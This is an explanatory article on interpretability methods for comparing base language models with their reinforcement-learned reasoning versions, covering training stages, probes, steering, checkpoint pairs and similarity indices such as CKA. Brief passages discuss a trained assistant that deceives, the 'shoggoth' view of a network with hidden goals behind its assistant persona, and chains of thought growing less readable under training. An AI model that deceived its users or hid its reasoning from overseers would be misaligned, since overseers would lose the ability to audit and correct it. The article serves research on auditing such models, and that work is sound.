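# Comparing the Internals of Base Models and Their Reinforcement-Learned Reasoning Versions

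## Base models, reasoning models and what a comparison can show

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make one by taking a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and training it further, largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The two models normally have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can therefore run both on the same text and compare what happens inside them.

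Comparing the two models is meant to show how much of the base model remains in the reasoning model. Reinforcement learning may mostly have taught the base model when to apply abilities it already had, or it may have built mechanisms that the base model lacks. The difference matters for auditing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, expect a trained assistant that deceives someone to represent the deception much as the base model represented deceitful people in its training text. If they are right, auditors can use that text to find the relevant structures in the assistant. They could not rely on it to find structures that were newly built during training.

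### From base model to reasoning model

Training runs through several stages, and each starts from the weights that the previous one left behind.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Doing this well is demanding. Marks and colleagues point out that a model that correctly continues a worked solution to 347 × 28 needs some version of the multiplication procedure, and one that continues a story about two coworkers after the same job has to keep track of what each of them wants.

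Mid-training continues the same training on selected text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with a larger share of code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning and long documents among its targets. In the open model Olmo 3, mid-training used 100 billion tokens, against 6 trillion for pretraining, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The checkpoint that the developers released as the "base" comes after mid-training, so a structure that seems to come from general web text may have formed during later training on mathematics.

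The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For a reasoning model, the answers contain long worked reasoning, and a round of SFT on them before reinforcement learning is called a cold start. Training sometimes ends here. A distilled reasoning model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote, usually with no reinforcement learning of its own. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse.

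The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The main difference from SFT is that the model learns from its own output instead of from reasoning supplied to it. At the start, RLVR can therefore only strengthen things the model already does at least occasionally, though this may not stay true after many thousands of updates. Developers can also skip SFT and apply RLVR directly to a base model, which is called zero-RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes both routes.

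Because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, developers can save the model before and after any stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that for the earlier model OLMo 2, SFT starts from the end of mid-training, preference tuning from the final SFT model, and RLVR from the final preference-tuned model. Two such saved versions make a checkpoint pair. A pair that spans all the stages shows their combined effect, so it cannot by itself show that reinforcement learning caused a change.

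### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A model turns each token of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, activations change with the input.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what a layer does to it. Leaving aside some details, if x is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

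h = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

new x = h + MLP(h)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. In the phrase "the muddy river bank", the vector at "bank" starts out the same as it would in "the savings bank", and attention then adds information from "river" that distinguishes the two uses. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what an early layer writes can remain available to much later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

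A widely held hypothesis says that models represent many concepts as directions in this vector space. Arditi and colleagues list work on truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic. To find a direction for sentiment, a researcher could run a model on a hundred glowing film reviews and a hundred damning ones, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract:

v = (average over glowing reviews) − (average over damning reviews)

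The resulting vector v, a difference in means, points from negative to positive sentiment. The projection of a new sentence's activation onto v gives a rough sentiment score. The same method works for more unusual properties. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines its axis as the difference between a model's average activation as its default assistant and its average activations when playing other characters.

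A linear probe starts from the same activations but learns its direction by fitting a classifier. For example, a researcher labels a few thousand words as nouns or verbs, trains the classifier to distinguish them using only the activations, and tests it on words it has not seen. High accuracy means that someone outside the model can recover the distinction by drawing a flat boundary through activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes years of such work on syntax, meaning and sentence length, and adds that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

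In steering, the researcher changes the activations instead of just reading them, adding a multiple of v at a chosen layer while the model writes. If adding the sentiment direction makes a lukewarm hotel review enthusiastic, the direction affects what the model writes. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, apply steering to backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They take the average activation shortly before backtracking begins, subtract the average over reasoning in general, and add the result to the activations of a running model. Such tests need controls, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can disturb a model. Ward and colleagues use random noise and vectors taken from other kinds of reasoning step. Because the base model and the reasoning model trained from it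 have activations of the same width, a researcher can also compute a vector in one and add it to the other.

### The mask picture

In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the internet user TetraspaceWest drew the base model GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a story by H. P. Lovecraft. A second drawing beside it showed the same monster holding up a small smiley mask, to represent GPT-3 after training on human feedback. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces how the drawing became a standard image of post-training. The mask picture is the view that post-training puts a trained character over a base model whose other dispositions remain underneath.

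*how does reinforcement learning affect models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a model that has learned to predict the writing of rude Larry, polite Bob and helpful Alice. Fine-tuning on helpful answers pushes the model towards writing like Bob and Alice, and makes it unlikely to write like Larry. But this doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about Larry's writing, and the right prompt might still make it write like him.

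This picture is easily confused with the stronger claim that whatever lies beneath the mask has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe a range of positions on that claim. On the shoggoth view, the network itself is an agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. On what they call the operating-system view, the network is more like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. An intermediate view adds a "router", a simple learned mechanism that picks which character to show and may serve a goal that no single character has. Old dispositions could survive under any of these views, which differ over what, if anything, controls them.

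For reasoning models, the dispute that matters is over what happens to the model's old dispositions when reinforcement learning becomes a large part of training. The Larry story suggests that they are suppressed, so they are still there but rarely show. Another possibility is that training removes them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares a model's learned habits to traders in a market, who gain or lose money according to how well they predict. On this analogy, post-training takes away the money of the traders behind everything except the assistant, until the model can no longer write other kinds of text.

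The same essay also argues that reinforcement learning builds something new. To reason at length, a model needs mechanisms that produce several different answers, keep them from repeating one another, and compare them with the question. The essay holds that RLVR improves these mechanisms, which have little to do with anyone's character. One commenter in the forum discussion of *the persona selection model* goes further and expects the distinction between the assistant and the underlying network to break down as training moves the model away from being "just a text predictor". If it does, it would make little sense to ask what the network is like beneath the assistant.

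Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what is already there. They compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, where evolution adapted one set of bones to many purposes instead of growing a second set. A base model can already simulate many kinds of people pursuing goals, so adapting that ability is an easy way to satisfy the training objective. They concede that the argument has limits, since networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to borrow from. Much heavier post-training gives a language model more opportunity to do something similar. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find that thinking in terms of characters predicted behaviour any worse, but they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

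The other side points out that chains of thought can become harder for people to read under strong reinforcement learning. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* takes this as a sign that training does more than choose among human-like characters. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle much about internals, because a model could produce odd text with old structures in a new arrangement or readable text with new structures.

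Behaviour alone often fits both views. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will give it a pleasant mathematics task if a coin lands heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The model had to complete the user's sentence rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model, over many variants of the test, typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. On the shoggoth view, this could be because the network has taken on the assistant's preferences, while on the operating system view, the assistant's traits could have leaked into everything the simulator writes. Making progress on this question requires examining the model's internals.

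### Intact, reweighted or created

Examining the models' internals helps only if it is clear in advance what each outcome would look like. For example, a model's activations might rise along a particular direction when the step it has just written is probably wrong.

Training has left this direction intact if the base model and the reasoning model both contain it and use it in the same way. On the same text, activation along the direction rises in the same places in both models, and steering either model along it changes the subsequent output in the same way.

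Training has reweighted a structure if both models contain it but the reasoning model uses it at different times or for a different purpose. For example, the base model might use a direction only to predict that a forum reply will contain a correction, while the same direction causes the reasoning model to return to an earlier step. Suppression is also a form of reweighting, because the structure is still present but is used less often.

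Training has created a structure in the reasoning model if nothing in the base model corresponds to it, and has removed a structure from the base model if nothing in the reasoning model corresponds to it.

These verdicts apply to single structures, not whole models. For example, training may reweight a direction the base model already had and create a new connection from it that triggers backtracking. Researchers who study the direction will then report reuse, while those who study the connection will report novelty, and both can be right.

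"Created" is also the hardest conclusion to support, because it requires showing that the base model has no counterpart. A researcher who finds none may have searched the wrong layer, or looked for one direction when the base model spreads the same information over several. But Marks and colleagues warn that structures inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training builds from scratch. If so, current tools would mostly find the inherited structures, and the evidence would overstate reuse.

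### Presence, readability and use

The definitions above depend on whether a structure is present and whether the model uses it, which are separate facts. Most available tools instead measure whether a researcher can read the structure, which is separate from both.

A probe may score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity. If the activations reveal which word is present, and most words belong mainly to one category, the probe scores well even if the activations contain no separate representation of grammar. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary but consistent label and train a second probe on those labels. The difference between the two probes' accuracies, known as selectivity, measures how much of the first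 probe's success goes beyond memorising words.

Even when a layer contains the information, later layers may not use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats this as the main concern about probing, which finds correlations and cannot show that a property affects the output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, using both probes and patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately at some positions where patching no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer at positions where probes recovered little about the count. The distinction between what a probe can read and what affects the answer does not depend on images, so it can apply to language models too.

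A researcher has to intervene to show that a model uses a property encoded in its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes, while steering adds one. However, a large added vector can push activations to values they never reach on their own, which shows what the model can do with a direction and not what it normally does. Removal can also miss a structure's role if the model can reach the same result another way.

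So a probe that works equally well on both checkpoints doesn't show whether training left the structure intact or reweighted it. The property may be just as readable after training even if the model now uses it entirely differently.

Researchers use five kinds of evidence to compare the two models. Geometric comparisons measure whether the models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Probes test whether a property that was readable in the base model is still readable in the reasoning model, and in the same direction. Feature methods break activations into many small components and identify which ones the two models share. In steering experiments, researchers change a structure to see what it does and whether it does the same in both models. Weight comparisons locate the changes training made to the network and test whether moving them into another checkpoint also transfers the behaviour.

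## Telling reinforcement learning apart from fine-tuning and distillation

Each of these methods finds differences between two models. Whether reinforcement learning caused those differences depends on what training separates the models. For many public reasoning models, that training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone or a mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two open reasoning models may differ simultaneously in training signal, reasoning style and the amount of computation they spend on an answer.

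### The DeepSeek-R1 family

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the DeepSeek-R1 models, which share a name but were trained in very different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a zero-RL model, which its developers trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program rewarded correct final answers and reasoning placed inside the required tags. Training then scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

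A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts at a question earned the same reward, the model learned nothing about which was better. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Any difference between the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero comes from reinforcement learning.

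DeepSeek-R1's training was more complicated. The developers first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long reasoning examples, a step they called a "cold start". They made these examples by filtering R1-Zero's solutions and rewriting them to be more readable. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, used it to write solutions to many more problems, and kept about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Then they went back to the original DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 or so examples. A last round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, produced R1.

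DeepSeek also released six smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterward. One started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions and so is not a base model in the sense used here.

Many interpretability researchers have studied the distilled models, which are far easier to run than a model with 671 billion parameters. For example, Ward and colleagues' work on backtracking compares Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version. Their results show what happens when a base model learns to imitate another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning shaped the text that the distilled model learned from, but it never updated the distilled model's own weights. If reinforcement learning built a new mechanism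 in the larger model, the smaller one might produce the same kind of text through a different mechanism.

### Adding up the stages

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. The total change from the base model to the final model is the sum of the changes made at each stage:

θ(final) − θ(base) = Δ(mid-training) + Δ(SFT) + Δ(preference tuning) + Δ(RL)

Each Δ is the weights after a stage minus the weights before it, and a skipped stage contributes zero. If the released "base" already includes mid-training, the first term is also zero. The same sum applies to the activations at one position in a fixed text.

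Researchers who compare only the base and final models can attribute a change to the wrong training stage. Suppose activation along some direction averages 1 in the base model, 5 after supervised fine-tuning and 3 after reinforcement learning. A researcher with only those two models would see a rise of 2 and might attribute it to reinforcement learning, which actually lowered the activation.

For DeepSeek-R1, the sum has only two terms:

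θ(R1) − θ(V3-Base) = Δ(SFT on 800,000 examples) + Δ(final RL)

R1's weights do not include the updates from the first round of reinforcement learning, because the developers restarted training from DeepSeek-V3-Base. That round affected R1 only through the solutions that the intermediate model wrote.

The terms are also not independent of one another, because reinforcement learning may change a fine-tuned model quite differently from a raw base model.

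### Pairs in common use

The table lists pairs that researchers can study, with the training that separates the two models in each.

| Earlier model | Later model | Training in between | What the pair isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | RL on a base model |
| Qwen2.5 base models | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | RL on a base model |
| Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and other base models | SimpleRL-Zoo | RL | RL on a base model, usually with a small total change |
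| Qwen2.5 and Llama models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SFT | Imitation of a reasoning model, with no RL |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | The combined effect only |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | The combined effect only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron ProRL | Long RLVR | RL on a model that already reasons at length |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | RL | RL after SFT on reasoning |
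| Each Olmo 3 checkpoint | The next checkpoint | One stage | That stage, given the ones before it |

The starting model in the Nemotron pair is a distilled reasoning model, so finding the same structure in both models doesn't show that pretraining produced it. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that DeepSeek distilled into, is also public. A researcher can compare all three models to measure the changes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning separately.

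### What each design can identify

In a zero-RL pair, the two models differ only by reinforcement learning, so these pairs provide the most direct evidence of what it does to a base model. They are less informative about reasoning models whose developers used SFT first, since those models could already reason at length when reinforcement learning began.

Checkpoints saved after every stage fill that gap, though a stage's effect depends heavily on its place in the sequence. Guo and colleagues report that R1's AIME accuracy was 59.0% after the cold start, 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning, 78.1% after the large round of SFT and 79.8% at the end. The final round of reinforcement learning added less than two points in mathematics, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges the quality of answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. The developers had added rewards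 for general helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 steps of that round. A researcher who compared the models just before and after it might find mostly changes in how R1 talks to users. DeepSeek's list of released weights doesn't include the intermediate models, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

Researchers can make this comparison with Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, as well as zero-RL models from the same base. They can test whether reinforcement learning changes the same structures with and without prior SFT, which few other model families allow. The developers also released the training data, so researchers can check whether a behaviour in the base model was common in the text it was trained on.

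Another approach is to train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. Any difference between the copies then can't be due to the base model or the problems. Public models allow only a rough version of this comparison. After DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version of the same base scored 72.6%. But the distilled model learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, and the two did not train on the same set of problems.

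### A matched comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a closer version of this experiment. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and assembled 47,000 mathematics problems from two existing collections. They trained one version with RLVR on these problems and two with SFT on solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so they trained one SFT version on each kind of answer.

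They tested all the models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and science questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions and answering questions about a passage.

To measure how far training had moved the hidden states, they ran each model on questions from these tests. At every layer they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept the top two directions and computed the activations' average position along each. Averaging these positions over all L layers gives one point per model:

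z = (1/L) × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L)

The shift is the straight-line distance between the trained model's point and the base model's point.

| | Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mathematics (%) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Accuracy, other reasoning (%) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy, non-reasoning (%) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| Hidden-state shift, mathematics | 0 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
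| Hidden-state shift, other reasoning | 0 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Hidden-state shift, non-reasoning | 0 | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |

The accuracies are plain averages of the four benchmark scores in each group. (Two of the averages that the paper prints for other reasoning, including 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model, don't match the individual scores.)

On mathematics, the reinforcement learning model gained slightly more accuracy than the long-reasoning SFT model while its hidden states moved less than half as far. This is good evidence that a model can learn to solve these problems without as large a shift in its hidden states as SFT produced.

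The result for non-reasoning tasks is much weaker. Huan and colleagues argue that SFT damages general abilities because it disturbs the model's representations, which reinforcement learning preserves. But the long-reasoning SFT model and the reinforcement learning model shifted by almost the same amount, 38.2 and 36.9. The SFT model lost about 25 points of accuracy while the reinforcement learning model gained about 8, so the size of this shift doesn't explain the loss.

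The measure is also crude. It reduces thousands of dimensions to two and compares only averages, and movements in opposite directions at different layers can cancel out. Training could therefore reorganise a model's activations a good deal and still produce a small measured shift.

The researchers measured changes in the output in two ways. The first was the KL divergence between the trained model's and the base model's probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities,

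KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

This measure is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. On mathematics problems, it was 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.372 for the direct-answer SFT model. On instruction-following prompts, the values were 0.019 and 0.283.

The second measure, rank shift, was how far below the top the base model ranked each token in the trained model's response. If the trained model writes "Wait" where the base model ranks it twelfth, the shift is 11. The average shift was 0.98 for the reinforcement learning model and 10.6 for the direct-answer SFT model. So the reinforcement learning model mostly wrote tokens that its base model ranked at or near the top.

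These SFT figures come from the version that gained under five points in mathematics, so the comparison is not between two equally successful ways of teaching a model to reason. Response length skews the paper's worked examples. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement learning model produced 14 tokens with a changed rank and an SFT model produced 158, but the SFT model's response was far longer, including a repetitive stretch of 3,120 tokens, and so had many more chances to differ.

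The two branches started from the same model and used the same problems, but the SFT models learned from another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was also 50 times higher for SFT. The experiment therefore compares two whole training setups and can't show which part of them caused the larger drift.

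One way to separate the two explanations would be to run SFT on the base model's own correct solutions. If the resulting model drifted as little as the reinforcement learning model, the source of the training text would be the likely cause. Running SFT at several learning rates would test whether the learning rate is responsible.

### Reasoning text in the base model

Even when two models differ only by reinforcement learning, the base model may have already seen a lot of reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure helps the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

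To test whether reinforcement learning depends on reasoning-model text in the pretraining data, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, the trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce large gains without text from o1 in the pretraining data. But the release date doesn't rule out other reasoning text. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, also before o1, and its developers still found answers from other models in its data.

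Mid-training can make the problem worse because developers often add reasoning text. The mid-training mixtures in *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) included several collections of worked reasoning in mathematics, code and science. The models wrote longer chains of reasoning after mid-training, before any reinforcement learning.

When a reasoning model reuses structure from its base model, the interpretation depends on where the base model learned that structure. Suppose a base model contains a direction for backtracking. It might have learned the direction from forum posts in which people correct themselves, or from transcripts of a reasoning model that an earlier developer trained by reinforcement learning. In the second case, the base model is already partly distilled. The direction still predates this model's own reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence of what the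 base model would have learned from human text alone.

Researchers can look for the structure in a checkpoint saved before mid-training, or search the training data if it is public. The strongest test would be to train two base models that differ only in whether their training data includes reasoning traces, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. This is expensive, but it could work at a small scale.

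### When little has changed

A structure may also survive reinforcement learning simply because training changed the model very little, as a short run might. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights in their models, while mid-training changed over 90%.

Hidden-state shifts vary widely among the public models that Huan and colleagues measured. The SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B shifted by only 0.6 on mathematics, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 3.3% to 15.7%. DAPO-Qwen-32B, another zero-RL model, shifted by 2.6 and went from 10.7% to 57.0%. S1.1-32B, an instruction-tuned model further trained with SFT, shifted by 2.4 and went from 16.7% to 59.0%. The last two models had similar shifts and gains despite their different training methods, so SFT doesn't always move a model further than RL does.

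Training settings also affect how far a model can move from its base. Many reinforcement learning methods penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy. If the reference stays fixed at the base model and the penalty is strong, the trained model's similarity to the base is partly due to the penalty. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a weak penalty and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which allowed drift to build up. Huan and colleagues turned the penalty off.

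The simplest way to control for how much each method changes the model is to save many checkpoints during SFT and choose one whose KL divergence from the base model matches that of the reinforcement learning model. If that checkpoint has lost a structure that the reinforcement learning model keeps, the total amount of change can't explain the difference. Researchers can also match the two models on accuracy gained, to compare how much each method disturbs the base model for the same improvement.

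Another option is to scale down the SFT change directly:

θ(scaled) = θ(base) + α × Δ(SFT), where α = size of Δ(RL) / size of Δ(SFT)

If SFT moved the weights ten times as far as reinforcement learning did, α is 0.1. The scaled model is then as far from the base as the reinforcement learning model is, but in the direction that SFT took. It may not reason well, so researchers should check what it can still do before they interpret its activations.

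Random changes to the base model's weights, equal in size to those made by reinforcement learning, give a useful baseline. If a probe works just as well after the random changes as after reinforcement learning, we can't conclude much about reinforcement learning in particular from its success. Testing the probe throughout a much longer training run would show whether the structure it detects lasts or just hadn't had time to change.

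It also helps to check that the chosen measure can detect changes that matter. DAPO-Qwen-32B had a hidden-state shift of only 1.1 on non-reasoning tasks, yet its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test in that group, fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

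## How similarity indices compare two checkpoints

Huan and colleagues measured the hidden-state shift by comparing only two average positions. A similarity index uses every activation at a layer to measure how similarly the two models arrange the same inputs. It gives one number per layer, and researchers can compute it without a hypothesis about what training changed, so it is an easy first comparison.

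### From text to a score

A researcher runs the same text through both models and records the residual stream after each layer. For each layer, this gives two matrices, X from the earlier model and Y from the later one. Each has N rows, one per token, and D columns, one per coordinate of the residual stream. Corresponding rows of X and Y represent the same token in the same context.

The researcher then centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average. If training added the same vector to every token's activation, centring removes that change, which Huan and colleagues' measure could have detected.

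The most widely used index is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY pairs one coordinate of X with one coordinate of Y and is large if the two rise and fall together across the tokens. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

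CKA can be understood more intuitively as the cosine similarity between two N × N tables, one for each model, that hold the dot products between the activations of every pair of tokens. It falls when tokens that lie close together in one model lie far apart in the other.

Rotating or reflecting all the points together, or reordering their coordinates, preserves their dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number, doesn't change CKA either. CKA does change when the points are stretched along only some directions, or when one group of tokens moves relative to the rest.

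Ignoring rotation makes sense for networks that started from different random weights, because their coordinates have no shared meaning. But a reasoning model inherits its coordinates from its base model, so a rotation between the two would be a real change in which direction represents a given feature. Because CKA ignores rotation, even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a probe or steering vector from one model will work in the other.

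### Three other measures

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation O that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

distance² = the smallest value of ‖XO − Y‖² over all rotations O

Researchers usually scale both matrices to length 1 first, so the squared distance runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2. The distance ignores the same transformations as CKA, but the fitted O also shows how the two models' coordinates correspond. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses O to check whether each coordinate in one model matches one coordinate in the other or a mixture of many. It treats the squared entries in each row of O as probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low for a one-to-one match and high for a mixture.

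Per-dimension correlation allows no rotation at all. If xⱼ and yⱼ are the centred columns for coordinate j, then

rⱼ = (xⱼ · yⱼ) / (‖xⱼ‖ × ‖yⱼ‖)

and the score is the average of rⱼ over all D coordinates. It drops if training rotates the activations, even when the rotation preserves all the information. But it ignores the size of each coordinate. If training triples one coordinate on every token, rⱼ is still 1.

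Nearest-neighbour overlap concentrates on small neighbourhoods. For each token i, the researcher finds the k tokens with the most similar activations in each model, usually by cosine similarity. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours, their Jaccard index is

Jᵢ = (number of tokens in both Aᵢ and Bᵢ) / (number of tokens in either)

and the score is the average over all tokens. The values run lower than a reader might expect. With k = 10 and six shared neighbours, Jᵢ is 6/14, or 0.43. Like CKA, the overlap ignores rotation and uniform scaling. It can also miss a large rearrangement in which whole clusters of tokens move apart but each token keeps its neighbours.

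### A worked example

Suppose model A has two features, a and b. Model B keeps a but has a different feature, b′, in place of b. Their values on four inputs are:

| Input | a | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every column already averages zero. The dot product of a with itself is 100, and that of b or b′ with itself is 1. All the dot products between different features are 0, so b and b′ are uncorrelated. XᵀY therefore has a single non-zero entry, 100, while XᵀX and YᵀY each have 100 and 1 on the diagonal:

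CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10000/10001 ≈ 0.9999

Training has replaced one of the two features, but CKA has dropped by only one part in ten thousand. Losing that feature could have a large effect on the model. A linear probe can separate inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4 in model A by reading b, but no linear probe can do so in model B.

The other measures give very different answers:

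| Measure | Ignores | Can miss | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Changes in low-variance features | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance² (0 to 2) | Rotation, uniform scaling | The same, but less severely | 0.02 |
| Per-dimension correlation | Rescaling of any one coordinate | Changes in a coordinate's size | 0.5 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling | Movements of whole clusters | 1 |

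The Procrustes distance is 1% of its maximum, which is small but a hundred times the drop in CKA. Per-dimension correlation is 1 for a and 0 for b, but only because each feature here has its own coordinate. In a real model, features usually spread over many coordinates. Neighbour overlap falls to 1/3 with k = 2 but stays at 1 with k = 1, because every input keeps its nearest neighbour.

CKA misses the change because it weights uncorrelated features by the square of their variance. Feature a has 100 times the variance of feature b, so it counts 10,000 times as much.

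CKA also gives little weight to rare features, for the same reason, even if they are strong when they appear. A feature that has strength s on a fraction p of tokens and is off on the rest has variance p(1 − p)s². If it is on for a thousandth of tokens, it has about 250 times less variance than an equally strong feature that is on for half of them, and counts about 60,000 times less in CKA. A signal that appears just before a model backtracks could easily be this rare. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that training preserved the main ways activations vary, but very weak evidence that it created no new features.

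### What a high score implies

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) give the best defence of CKA in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They show that CKA measures how well linear readouts from the two models agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks.

Linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between linear readouts from two models' activations, X and Y. Both readouts are fitted to the same target z, which assigns a number to each input. If the fit penalises large weights in the way Harvey and colleagues specify, the weights are proportional to Xᵀz and Yᵀz, so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz. The dot product of the two predictions measures their agreement. Averaging it over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, then normalising, gives exactly linear CKA.

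This gives the index a meaning beyond geometry, since later layers also read the residual stream partly through linear maps. But an average over random targets can be high even when the readout fails on the one target that matters. In the worked example, a readout recovers b perfectly from model A but returns zero for every input in model B.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only if the models differ in few dimensions, so Procrustes is the stricter test.

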